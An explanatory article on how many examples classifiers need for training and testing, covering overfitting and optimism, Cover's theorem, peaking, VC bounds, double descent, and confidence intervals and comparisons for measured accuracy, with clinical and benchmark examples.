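# How many examples a classifier needs, and how overfitting distorts accuracy in small datasets

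## What is being estimated, and why there are two sample sizes

A classifier is a rule that assigns cases to classes, such as tumour or no tumour, spam or not spam. A computer derives the rule from examples whose class people already know. Each example has measured properties, such as a patient's age or the height of a peak in a spectrum. The properties that the rule may use are its features, which medical statisticians call predictors. The training set consists of all the examples that shape the rule, including any that influenced a choice such as which features to keep. A test set consists of examples that played no part in building the rule and serve only to measure how well it works.

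The separation matters because a classifier can fit chance patterns in its training set that do not hold in new cases. This is called overfitting, and it tends to get worse with more features and fewer examples. A small study can therefore report an accuracy far from what its classifier would achieve in use.

Suppose a hospital team wants to predict a complication that affects 30% of its patients. Its model has 20 predictor parameters, which are coefficients estimated from data. A model can have more parameters than predictors. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) describes a model for predicting death after a heart attack that has eight predictors but 10 parameters, because one predictor, a four-level grading of heart failure, needs three coefficients. The hospital team has no data yet, and must decide how many patients to recruit and how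 to allocate them.

### Three things that "accuracy" can mean

Suppose the team has trained its classifier on a training set D of n patients. The phrase "the accuracy of the classifier" could now refer to any of these:

- Apparent accuracy: the share of the n training patients whom the classifier labels correctly.
- True accuracy, A(D): the probability that this one classifier, with D held fixed, labels a new patient from the same population correctly.
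- Average true accuracy, A(n): the mean of A(D) over all the training sets of size n that the team might have drawn from that population.

Apparent accuracy is the only accuracy the team can observe directly, and it is usually too high because the same patients were used to build the rule and to test it. Optimism is the amount by which apparent performance exceeds true performance.

Efron and Tibshirani (1997), in *Improvements on Cross-Validation*, use an example in which the optimism is very large, and credit it to a 1984 book by Breiman and colleagues. Each example's label is decided by a coin toss, so the features carry no information about it. The classifier is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives every case the label of the most similar training example. Each training case is most similar to itself, so the rule gets 100% of the training set right. It gets 50% of new cases right,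 as any other rule would, because their labels are also coin tosses. Collecting more data does not help, and the two figures are still 100% and 50% with a million training examples.

In the coin-toss example, A(D) and A(n) are equal because every training set leads to the same 50% accuracy. With informative features, they can differ. In *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models* (2013), Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise five types of cell from how each cell scatters laser light. They simulated 100 small datasets of up to 25 cells per type and tested the resulting classifiers on tens of thousands of further simulated cells, which measured each one's true performance almost exactly. One dataset produced classifiers that were exceptionally good at spotting white blood cells, but close to the worst 5% for red blood cells and for one line of breast cancer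 cells. The method and sample size were the same throughout, so this dataset's results differed from the others' only because of which training cells were drawn.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) point out in *Cross-validation* that someone about to deploy a particular model cares about how well that model performs, A(D), whereas a researcher comparing two fitting methods cares about the average, A(n). A team that is still planning its study has no D, so it can only reason about A(n) and how widely A(D) varies around it. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) sets out two planning targets. The weaker target is a sample size at which the average model is good enough. The stricter one is a sample size that gives a high probability, typically 80%, that the team's single training set yields a good enough model. This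 probability is called the assurance. The hospital will train its model once, on one set of patients, so the stricter target is closer to what it wants.

### Reading a confusion table

Most medical classifiers first produce a probability, and a threshold then turns the probability into a class. Say the team tests its classifier on 200 new patients, 60 of whom develop the complication, and gets these (invented) counts:

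| | Complication | No complication | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier predicts complication | 42 | 21 | 63 |
| Classifier predicts no complication | 18 | 119 | 137 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the complication whom the classifier labels correctly, here 42 out of 60, or 70%. Specificity is the same share among patients without it, here 119 out of 140, or 85%. Overall accuracy is 161 out of 200, or 80.5%. The different denominators matter for sample size. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas in which the precision of sensitivity depends only on the patients who have the outcome, so only 60 of the 200 patients in this test count towards it.

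The classifier's accuracy is 80.5%, but a useless rule that predicts "no complication" for everybody scores 70% on the same patients. Accuracy becomes more misleading as the outcome gets rarer. If the complication affected 3% of patients and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the classifier would be right 84.6% of the time and the useless rule 97% of the time. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, warn that accuracy can look deceptively high for this reason. They count an outcome as rare when fewer than 40% of patients have it, so the hospital's complication, at 30%, is rare by their definition.

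Accuracy also gives false positives and false negatives equal weight, though they are seldom equally bad. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% to decide on advanced surgery, which means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a cancer. At such a threshold, accuracy is an improper measure, meaning that a model with wrong probabilities can, on average, score higher than one whose probabilities are exactly right.

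The c-statistic (also called the AUC) does not use a threshold. Pairing each of the 60 patients who had the complication with each of the 140 who did not gives 8,400 pairs, and the c-statistic is the share of pairs in which the patient with the complication received the higher predicted risk. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The c-statistic depends only on how the predicted risks rank the patients. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change it, even though no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery.

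The probabilities themselves therefore need a check, and the usual one for overfitting is the calibration slope, which comes from regressing the actual outcomes on the predicted log-odds (the logarithm of the risk divided by one minus the risk). A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1, which is typical of an overfitted model, means that the predictions are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. Riley and colleagues built their heart-attack model on 2,188 patients, of whom 135 died, and tested it on 38,642 others. The c-statistic was a respectable 0.81, but the slope was 0.72, mainly because the model overstated risks above 20%. With a slope of 0.72 and no other error, patients with a predicted risk of 90% would have an actual risk of about 83%, and patients with a predicted risk of 10% would have an actual risk of about 17%.

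All of these measures have apparent, true and average versions, just as accuracy does. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, show how much these versions can differ. They drew samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients from the records of a trial with 20,207 injured patients, 500 samples at each size, and fitted a model of death within 28 days to each sample. The model used four clinical predictors and ten that were noise. The apparent c-statistic in the small samples ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, and its average was well above 0.815, the c-statistic of a model fitted to all the patients. This gap almost disappeared in very large samples. If anything, the comparison understates the optimism in small samples, because a model fitted to 200 patients would have a c-statistic below 0.815 on new patients.

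### Where chance comes in

Shamsutdinova and colleagues list four sources of randomness in a study's reported performance, and a larger training set properly addresses only one of them.

Outcomes are partly unpredictable. Suppose two thirds of the hospital's patients have a 10% risk of the complication and the remaining third have a 70% risk, which makes 30% overall. A classifier given every patient's exact risk would still mislabel one patient in six. Training on more patients can't reduce that error, though measuring something new about each patient could.

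The random selection of the training set is another source of variation. A different 300 patients from the same hospital would have given different coefficients and so a different classifier. This variation shrinks as the training set grows, because large samples resemble one another more closely than small ones do. Calculations of training sample size are about this variation.

Many algorithms also take random steps while fitting. A neural network starts from random weights, and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) picks features at random for each tree, so two runs on the same data can give different classifiers. Averaging over several runs reduces this variation somewhat, but more data does not fully remove it.

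Finally, the result depends on which patients are drawn for the test set. If the 60 patients with the complication in the table above had been easier to classify, the same classifier would have shown a higher sensitivity. More training patients may improve the classifier, but only more test patients make an estimate from a separate test set more precise.

### Building a good classifier and showing that it is good

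A study therefore needs one sample size for training and another for testing. Beleites and colleagues describe training as measuring the model's coefficients and testing as measuring its performance. In their cell experiment, about 20 training cells per type were enough to recognise white blood cells with a sensitivity of 90%. To estimate that sensitivity with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) no more than 10 percentage points wide, they would have needed about 140 white blood cells in the test set, seven times the number of training cells per type.

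The ratio of seven is specific to an easy recognition task. Beleites and colleagues also deliberately treated every cell as an independent example, meaning one that shares no patient, batch or other source with another, although many of the cells came from the same few donors. When they kept all of each donor's cells on the same side of the split, the best sensitivity they could get for white blood cells fell from 0.97 to 0.87. The sample size is therefore the number of donors, patients or batches, even if the spreadsheet has thousands of rows.

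A classifier needs more training cases when it has more parameters, its predictors are weaker or its algorithm is more flexible. The number of test cases needed depends instead on how good the classifier is and how precisely its performance must be measured. A neural network with a million parameters and a rule with a single cut-off need the same number of test cases if both have a sensitivity of 90%. A surplus of training cases cannot make up for a shortage of test cases, or the reverse. If the hospital trained on 10,000 patients and tested on 30, about nine of the 30 would have the complication, and each would move the measured sensitivity by 11 percentage points, too much to tell whether the classifier was excellent.

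Small samples also make calibration estimates unreliable. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* illustrates this with a model that predicts whether patients in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate. The paper simulates outcomes from the model's own probabilities, so the model is perfectly calibrated, but calibration curves from 100 random samples of 100 patients each still varied widely around the true curve.

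Teams with few patients are reluctant to set any aside for testing, so they usually turn to cross-validation, which uses every patient for both training and testing. The team divides its patients at random into k equal groups, usually five or ten. It trains a classifier on all groups but one, tests it on the group left out, repeats this until each group has been left out once, and averages the k results. The weaknesses of cross-validation show mostly in small samples, but at any sample size it estimates something different from a separate test set. A test set measures one particular classifier, while cross-validation evaluates a training procedure, and the model in hand may be better or worse than the procedure's average (*Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate*, 2023). Bates and colleagues proved this for ordinary linear regression. If the hospital team ran five-fold cross-validation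 on 300 patients, it would train five classifiers on 240 patients each, report their average accuracy, and then use a sixth classifier trained on all 300.

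## Why classifiers overfit when examples are few or features many

Like the nearest-neighbour rule, a linear rule can fit coin-toss labels perfectly if it has enough features, and we can count exactly how often this happens. A linear rule multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts one class if the total exceeds a threshold and the other if not. With two features, the rule amounts to a straight line across a scatter plot. Logistic regression, a common model for problems like the hospital's, becomes a linear rule once the team picks a risk threshold.

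### Separating random labels

Three points in a plane can be divided between two classes in eight ways, and a straight line can produce all eight unless the points lie on one line. Four points have 16 possible labellings, and a line can produce 14 of them. If the four points are the corners of a square, a line cannot produce the two labellings in which opposite corners share a class and adjacent corners do not. With six points, a line can produce 32 of the 64 labellings.

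Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave the general count. A linear rule with p features can produce

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, p)]

of the 2ᴺ labellings of N points, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The points must be in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points of a plane lying on one line.

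The proof in Orhan's *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (2014) adds one point at a time. If a line that produces a given labelling of the existing points can also pass through the new point, shifting that line slightly puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling gives two new ones. Otherwise it gives only one. Forcing a line through a given point uses up one adjustable weight, so the number of labellings that double is the count for the existing points with one feature fewer. Repeating this step gives the formula.

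The share of labellings that the rule can produce equals the probability of getting at most p heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With up to p + 1 points there are at most p tosses, so the rule can produce every labelling. With 2(p + 1) points there are 2p + 1 tosses, and by symmetry the share is one half. With 50 features, a linear rule can therefore separate 50 patients whatever their labels. With 20 features, it can separate 21 patients under every labelling, 42 patients under half of the labellings, 50 patients under about 13%, and 100 patients under about one in a billion.

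Cover's *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (1965) extends the count to curved boundaries, which can separate more labellings, by replacing p + 1 with the number of adjustable weights. If the hospital team had 20 measurements and added all their squares and pairwise products, it would have 231 weights, including the threshold, and could fit any labelling of 231 patients.

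Cover's count treats all labellings as equally likely, which suits an outcome that affects half the patients and has nothing to do with the features. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out the other cases for logistic regression with normally distributed features. In large samples, a linear rule almost certainly separates the classes if the ratio of features to examples is above a sharp threshold, and almost certainly can't if it is below. The threshold is 0.5 for balanced random labels, as Cover found, but only about 0.255 when 90% of the cases belong to one class. For the hospital's 30% complication rate, their formula gives about 0.45. Informative features lower the threshold further. Once the classes separate, ordinary logistic regression has no finite best fit, because larger weights always fit the training set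 better and push the predicted risks towards 0% and 100%.

Two rules that both separate the training examples perfectly can still put a new point in different classes. Cover called such a point ambiguous. With many features and a random separable labelling, nearly every new point is ambiguous until there are more than twice as many examples as features. Even with ten examples per feature, about one new point in nine is ambiguous by his formula.

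### A model with known true accuracy

Most real features carry some information, and a simple model shows how overfitting then affects apparent and true accuracy. Two equally common classes have p independent, normally distributed features with variance 1, and the class centres are a distance δ apart. The training set has N examples, half from each class. The classifier averages the training examples in each class and gives a new case the label of the nearer average. If it used the exact centres instead, its accuracy would be Φ(δ/2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For δ = 2 this is 84%, the highest accuracy any rule can achieve.

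The classifier has only the averages, though. In each feature, the difference between the two class averages has a sampling variance of 4/N, half from each class. Over p features, the squared errors add up to about 4p/N. With many features, the error is mostly at right angles to the true difference, so by Pythagoras the averages lie about L = √(δ² + 4p/N) apart.

Only a new case's position along the line joining the two averages affects its label. This line tilts away from the line joining the true centres, so the true centres are only δ²/L apart when measured along it. New cases still spread around their centre with a standard deviation of 1, and the boundary lies about halfway between the centres. Therefore

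true accuracy ≈ Φ(δ²/(2L)) = Φ((δ/2)/√(1 + 4p/(Nδ²))).

The training cases sit differently on the same line. They are centred on the averages themselves, which lie the full length L apart, chance errors included. Therefore

apparent accuracy ≈ Φ(L/2) = Φ(½√(δ² + 4p/N)).

Raudys (1998), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality and Small Sample Properties of Classifiers*, gives an equivalent formula for the true error and traces it to a paper he published in Russian in 1967. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, proved a version that also allows classes of unequal size. For δ = 2, the two formulas give:

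| Features | Training examples | True accuracy | Apparent accuracy | Optimism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 50 | 82% | 86% | 4 points |
| 100 | 50 | 72% | 96% | 24 points |
| 1,000 | 50 | 59% | 100% | 41 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 76% | 92% | 16 points |

The extra features add no information here, because δ stays at 2. They only add chance errors, which lower the true accuracy and raise the apparent accuracy. The two numbers inside Φ always multiply to δ²/4, so when overfitting raises one by some factor, it lowers the other by the same factor. A team that watched only its apparent accuracy would think each batch of features had improved the classifier.

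For a given δ, true and apparent accuracy depend only on the ratio of features to examples. A study with 50 features and 50 examples would have the same true accuracy (76%) and apparent accuracy (92%) as one with 1,000 of each. With 1,000 features, a team would need roughly 10,000 examples to get within about one point of the 84% ceiling.

All this assumes the team knows the variances and correlations of the features. Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method, has to estimate them too. In Raudys's formula, estimating them divides the number inside Φ by a further √(N/(N − p)), which grows without limit as the number of features, p, approaches the number of examples, N. With 40 features, 50 examples and δ = 2, the true accuracy is 77% if the team knows these values and 63% if it has to estimate them.

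### When an informative feature does harm

Even a feature that carries information can make a classifier worse. In *A Problem of Dimensionality*, Trunk (1979) constructed a two-class problem with independent features of variance 1, where feature i has a mean of 1/√i in one class and −1/√i in the other. Every feature helps to tell the classes apart, but each helps less than the one before. As features are added, the error tends to zero if the class means are known, but to one half if they must be estimated from a fixed number of examples.

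Under the formula for true accuracy, a classifier with 50 training examples improves to about 97% at around 80 features, then falls to 92% at 1,000 features and 75% at 10,000. If the centres were known instead of estimated, accuracy would be 99.7% at 1,000 features and 99.9% at 10,000. Estimating the centres lowers accuracy because the squared estimation error grows in direct proportion to the number of features, while the squared distance between the centres grows only like the logarithm of that number.

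Hughes (1968), in *On the mean accuracy of statistical pattern recognizers*, had already found a similar rise and fall without assuming normal distributions. He divided the possible measurements into cells, estimated the probability of each class in each cell from training examples, and averaged the resulting accuracy over all possible problems. For a training set of fixed size, the average accuracy rose to a peak as the number of cells grew, then fell. Many researchers still call this the Hughes phenomenon. Van Campenhout (1978), in *On the Peaking of the Hughes Mean Recognition Accuracy*, showed that Hughes's explanation is flawed because it compares models that are not statistically comparable. According to *Hughes phenomenon*, a page on the pattern-recognition site 37steps, the problems that Hughes averaged over with n + 1 cells are not the n-cell problems with an extra measurement, so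 his curve does not follow any one set of problems as features are added. Trunk's example avoids this mistake because it keeps the same two classes throughout.

Researchers had observed peaking many times in practice, so the evidence for it did not depend on Hughes's analysis. By 1991 it was part of a wider body of work on small samples, which Raudys and Jain reviewed in *Small sample size effects in statistical pattern recognition* (1991), where they also recommended sample sizes for training and testing. A companion article on neural networks, Jain and Raudys's *On Training Sample Size and Complexity of Artificial Neural Net Classifier* (1992), lists peaking alongside optimistic error rates on the training set and the need for simpler algorithms and fewer features. They explain that a new feature never hurts the best possible classifier, but that in a finite sample the extra estimation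 error can outweigh the information the feature brings.

How sharp the peak is depends on the order in which features are added. In Trunk's example, the best features come first. 37steps' *Trunk's example* points out that someone who knew this order would give the later features less weight, which removes the peak. If the first 1,000 features are added in random order, the average error also shows no peak, but the very good results with a few features are lost. The error with all 1,000 features is the same in any order.

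Using every feature can make a classifier much less accurate. Fan and Fan simulated 60 training cases with 4,500 features, of which only about 90 differed between the classes, many of them weakly. Classifiers that used all the features got 25% of new cases wrong on average. When they used only the features that differed most clearly between the classes in the training set, the average error fell as low as 1.3%.

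### Choosing among many classifiers

A more general bound on optimism needs no assumption about normal distributions or about how the classifiers work. Suppose a team has k classifiers, all fixed in advance, and measures their accuracy on the same n independent examples. For any single classifier, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability that measured and true accuracy differ by more than ε at no more than 2e^(−2nε²). The probability that this happens to at least one of the k classifiers is at most k times as large. Setting that equal to a chosen failure probability η and solving for ε gives the result: with probability at least 1 − η, the gap for every one of the k classifiers is at most

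√((ln k + ln(2/η))/(2n)).

With 100 examples and 95% confidence (η = 0.05), the bound is 14 percentage points for one classifier and 23 points for 1,000. Gaps of that order can occur. If 1,000 classifiers guessed independently, the best would typically get about 66 of the 100 cases right, 16 points above its true accuracy of 50%. The bound depends on the number of classifiers only through its logarithm, so a million classifiers would raise it to just 30 points. Halving the bound takes four times as many examples. To bring it down to 5 points for 1,000 classifiers, the team would need about 2,100 examples.

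The bound covers training as well, if training is treated as choosing from a list of possible rules. It also covers using a test set to choose among finished classifiers, a procedure Devroye (1988) analysed in *Automatic pattern recognition*.

There are infinitely many possible weights for a linear rule, which makes ln k infinite and the bound useless. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis avoided this problem by counting the labellings that a family of rules can produce instead of the rules themselves. The VC dimension of a family, named after them, is the largest number of points for which it can produce every possible labelling. For linear rules with p features it is p + 1, which follows from Cover's count. Beyond that number of points, the number of labellings the family can produce grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ. This gives a similar bound, with ln k replaced by roughly the VC dimension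 times the logarithm of n.

These bounds require far more data than classifiers usually need. Jain and Raudys applied one to a neural network with two inputs and three hidden units (the units between input and output), which has a VC dimension of about 8. The bound required 10,523 examples to guarantee a true error of at most 15% given a training error of 5%, and even then the guarantee could fail half the time. In a simulation, they trained such a network on 80 examples and got a true error of 6%. For a network with 20 inputs and 20 hidden units, the bound required about 2.2 million examples for a true error of 5%, but in an earlier experiment 8,800 examples were enough to reach that error.

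Part of the excess comes from the derivation, which replaces exact quantities with upper limits several times. Another part comes from the guarantee itself, which has to hold for every possible distribution of cases and every rule in the family, including rules that no sensible training method would pick. 37steps' *Curse of dimensionality* objects that the theory treats all labellings as equally probable, whereas in practice similar cases tend to belong to the same class. The theory actually assumes no such probabilities and allows for the worst case, but the objection still holds because real problems are seldom close to the worst case. A VC bound is therefore a poor way to choose a sample size, although it explains why richer families of rules can need more data.

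### Large networks and double descent

Modern neural networks seem to contradict this. Many predict new cases well even though they have far more parameters than training examples and label every training example correctly.

In the two-class model, a classifier that fits its training set perfectly can predict new examples very well, poorly or no better than chance. With 50 examples and 1,000 features, the apparent accuracy is 100% whether the labels are random (δ = 0), the classes overlap substantially (δ = 2) or they lie far apart (δ = 6), but the true accuracy is 50%, 59% and 95% respectively. *Interpolating Discriminant Functions in High-Dimensional Gaussian Latent Mixtures* (2022) describes a growing literature proving that, in models of this kind, the true error of a perfectly fitting classifier can even tend to zero.

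Test error can also fall, rise and then fall again as a model gains parameters, a pattern Belkin and colleagues named double descent in 2019. In linear regression, the peak comes where the number of parameters equals the number of examples. At that point only one set of weights fits the training data exactly, and it reproduces all the noise, often with very large weights. With more parameters, infinitely many sets fit exactly, and the usual method picks the one with the smallest weights, which can give much steadier predictions.

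In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) re-examined Belkin's experiments on methods other than neural networks. In one experiment, Belkin's team grew a single decision tree to full size, then added parameters by averaging more and more full-sized trees. The graph's horizontal axis showed the total number of parameters, so it combined two changes with different effects. A bigger tree can memorise more noise, whereas averaging over more trees smooths the noise out. When Curth and colleagues varied tree size and number of trees separately, neither produced a second descent. They could also move or remove the peak by changing when they switched from growing the tree to adding trees.

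A similar switch occurs in linear regression. Curth and colleagues proved that, once there are more features than examples, the smallest-weights solution is equivalent to fitting n coefficients to n combinations of the features, where n is the number of examples. Adding more features improves the combinations but doesn't increase the number of coefficients fitted to the training labels. They then measured how many parameters each model effectively uses when it predicts new cases, and plotted the error against that number. Plotted this way, the double descent curves took the familiar U shape.

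*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) offers a related explanation for neural networks. Many weight settings fit the data perfectly, and some are flat, meaning that the weights can change considerably without worsening the fit. Flat settings take up more of the space as the network grows, so training is more likely to find one, and the data then determine fewer effective dimensions. Double descent may be uncommon in practice, however. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, perhaps because ordinary training practices such as early stopping (ending training before the fit is perfect) prevent it.

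The number of parameters is an unreliable measure of the capacity to overfit, even for the simple nearest-average rule. Raudys tested the rule on two problems, each with 100 features and a lowest possible error of 3%. In the first, every pair of features had a correlation of 0.3, and the classes differed along the direction in which the features varied together. The rule had an error of 3.2% with only five examples per class. In the second, the correlations were very slightly negative, and the classes differed by a tiny amount in every feature. The rule's error was still 49.7% with 200 examples per class, hardly better than guessing. Fisher's discriminant, which accounts for the correlations, had an error of 5.8% on both problems with 200 examples per class.

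Capacity therefore depends on the number of parameters, how the features vary together, and which solution the training method prefers. Shrinkage, which pulls the weights towards zero, reduces capacity without removing parameters. But a team with little data should not rely on the second descent in error. When 37steps trained Fisher's discriminant on Trunk's problem with 25 examples per class, the error peaked at 50 features and then fell, but the nearest-average rule did better at every number of features. An ordinary logistic regression with 20 parameters and a few hundred patients has too few parameters to reach such a peak, and in that range adding uninformative parameters makes overfitting worse.

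## How many examples a test needs

The hospital team can work out how large its test set should be much more easily than how large its training set should be. Once the classifier is final, it labels each new patient either correctly or incorrectly. If the patients are independent, the number of correct labels among n patients behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin that lands heads with probability p, the classifier's true accuracy.

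Measured accuracy therefore varies from one test set to another with a standard deviation, which statisticians call the standard error, of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error of a measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of test patients. With a true accuracy of 90% and 100 test patients, the standard error is 3 percentage points. About 95% of such test sets give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, here between 84% and 96%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many patients. The standard error is largest when p is 50%, so a team that can't estimate its classifier's accuracy in advance can plan for that value. The formula also works for sensitivity if n counts only the patients with the complication, and for specificity if n counts only those without it. It doesn't apply to cross-validation, where the training sets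 overlap and the error bars must be calculated differently.

### Intervals for small tests

The simplest confidence interval uses the measured accuracy in place of the unknown true accuracy, which makes it unreliable for small tests. If a classifier gets 18 of 20 patients right, the interval runs from 77% to an impossible 103%. If it gets all 20 right, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, which wrongly implies that the classifier is certain to be perfect.

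Researchers who evaluate language models have the same problem, because some of their benchmarks (fixed sets of questions for comparing models) are very small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, mention one with 15 competition mathematics problems. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions for models whose true accuracy they knew. Even with 100 questions, simple intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

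They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the one that Wilson published in 1927. Wilson's interval contains every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured accuracy, with the standard error calculated from p itself. For a measured accuracy a and z = 1.96, the limits are

(a + z²/(2n) ± z√(a(1 − a)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n).

Another option is the exact interval of Clopper and Pearson, which uses the binomial probabilities directly. It contains the truth at least 95% of the time, but Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary. These are Wilson's 95% intervals:

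| Test cases | 70% correct | 90% correct | 100% correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 48.1–85.5% | 69.9–97.2% | 83.9–100% |
| 50 | 56.2–80.9% | 78.6–95.7% | 92.9–100% |
| 100 | 60.4–78.1% | 82.6–94.5% | 96.3–100% |
| 500 | 65.8–73.9% | 87.1–92.3% | 99.2–100% |
| 1,000 | 67.1–72.8% | 88.0–91.7% | 99.6–100% |

A measured accuracy of 90% on 20 patients is thus compatible with a true accuracy of 70%, which the hospital could reach by predicting "no complication" for everybody. In the team's invented test of 200 patients, the sensitivity of 70% came from 60 patients and has an interval of 57% to 80%, while the specificity of 85% came from the other 140 and has an interval of 78% to 90%.

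### Choosing the size in advance

To plan a test, the team can turn the simple formula round. For a 95% interval of total width w, it needs

n = 4 × 1.96² × p(1 − p)/w².

If the team expects a sensitivity of 90% and wants an interval 10 percentage points wide, it needs 139 patients with the complication. Since 30% of patients develop it, a test set of about 463 patients would include 139 with the complication on average, but would fall short about half the time. Recruiting about 520 patients would make a shortfall unlikely.

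The number of examples a test needs depends heavily on the expected sensitivity. If the team expected 70%, it would need 323 patients with the complication and nearly 1,100 in all. Even a drop of one percentage point raises the number. Using a Bayesian interval, Beleites and colleagues needed about 140 test cells at 90%, and would need 153 at 89%.

Their study of blood and tumour cells used about 2,550 Raman spectra (laser-light measurements) of real cells, as well as the simulated ones. They trained classifiers on small datasets of increasing size and measured each classifier's sensitivity both by cross-validation within the small dataset and on a large set of other cells. The classifiers were often good, but cross-validation could not show this reliably. In one simulated dataset, the cross-validated sensitivity for a line of breast cancer cells rose and fell as single cells were added,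 while the large test set showed no such swings. Both measurements used the same classifiers, so the swings came from testing on so few cells.

Beleites and colleagues conclude that a good but imperfect classifier usually needs 75 to 100 test cases per class. This is better read as a minimum than as a target, because with 75 cases and a sensitivity of 90%, the Wilson interval is still 14 percentage points wide. With 90 of 100 white blood cells classified correctly, their interval ran from 83% to 94%. They considered 83% quite bad for such an easy cell type and 94% really good.

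### Why test cases must be independent

If test cases are related to training cases, the measured accuracy can be far too high. In the Raman study, this effect was much larger for the tumour cells, which came from five culture batches, than for the white blood cells. When Beleites and colleagues let cells from the same batch appear in both the training and test sets, the sensitivity for MCF-7, one of the two breast cancer lines, was 0.91. When they kept each batch together, it fell to 0.31. Sensitivity for the other two tumour lines fell from 0.75 to 0.38 and from 0.89 to 0.30. The classifier assigned MCF-7 cells to the three tumour lines in roughly equal shares, as random guessing among them would. Sensitivity for red blood cells, whose haemoglobin gives them an unmistakable spectrum, fell only from 0.99 to 0.97.

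The most likely explanation is that the classifier had learned to recognise batches. More cells from the same batches would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong figure.

Related test cases make the confidence interval too narrow, even if the measured accuracy is unbiased. Suppose the team tests on m measurements from each patient, and the correlation between two results from the same patient is ρ. The variance of the measured accuracy is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what the binomial formula gives. With 20 measurements from each of 50 patients and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 10.5, so the 1,000 measurements give about as much precision as 95 independent ones. If results from the same patient always agree, the 1,000 measurements give only as much precision as 50 independent ones.

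*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured this effect on language-model benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions, but they concern only 588 passages of text. Allowing for this clustering tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. The standard adjustment for clusters needs plenty of data. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, it gave poor intervals in small tests, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters worked at every size.

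Repeating a question helps less than adding a new one, for the same reason. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so averaging several answers removes some noise. In an example of Miller's, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, asking 100 questions ten times each is as precise as asking 250 questions once. However many times the 100 questions were repeated, the result would be no more precise than asking 300 questions once.

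### Showing that one classifier beats another

Comparing two classifiers usually takes more test cases than measuring one, because both results contain chance errors and the difference between them is often small. Beleites and colleagues calculated that distinguishing a sensitivity of 0.75 from one of 0.90 takes at least 100 cases of the relevant class per classifier, if the two classifiers are tested on separate cases. That number gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. If the old classifier was tested on only 25 cases, the power would be only 62% even with an unlimited number of test cases for the new one.

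Comparing two classifiers on the same patients takes fewer patients than testing each on a separate group. Patients whom both get right, or both get wrong, give no information about which is better. McNemar's test, the standard method, therefore uses only the patients on whom the classifiers disagree and compares their split with what coin tosses would produce. Say classifier A labels 165 of 200 patients correctly and classifier B labels 155 correctly. They disagree on 30 patients, of whom A gets 20 right and B gets 10. Thirty tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time, so A's 5-point lead could easily be luck.

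For planning, let d be the share of patients on whom the classifiers disagree and δ the true difference in accuracy. Each patient adds 1, −1 or 0 to A's lead, with a mean of δ and a variance of d − δ². For 80% power at the 5% level, δ must be 2.8 standard errors, which gives

n ≈ 7.85 × (d − δ²)/δ².

To detect a 5-point difference, the hospital needs about 310 patients if the classifiers disagree on 10% of them and about 930 if they disagree on 30%. If it is comparing sensitivities, it needs that many patients with the complication, and the whole test set must be more than three times as large.

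Classifiers that seldom disagree are therefore easier to tell apart. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, found that a gain of 3.0 points from one technique was stronger evidence than a gain of 3.5 points from another, because the first changed fewer answers. But any test needs enough disagreements to work. Even if every disagreement favours the same classifier, significance at the 5% level requires at least six, since a fair coin gives five identical results in a row 6% of the time. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) applies this to a benchmark of 60 tasks, where the observed gap must be at least 10 points. If a change truly fixed 5% of tasks and spoiled none, the test would have only about an 8% chance of detecting it, and an 80% chance would require 157 tasks.

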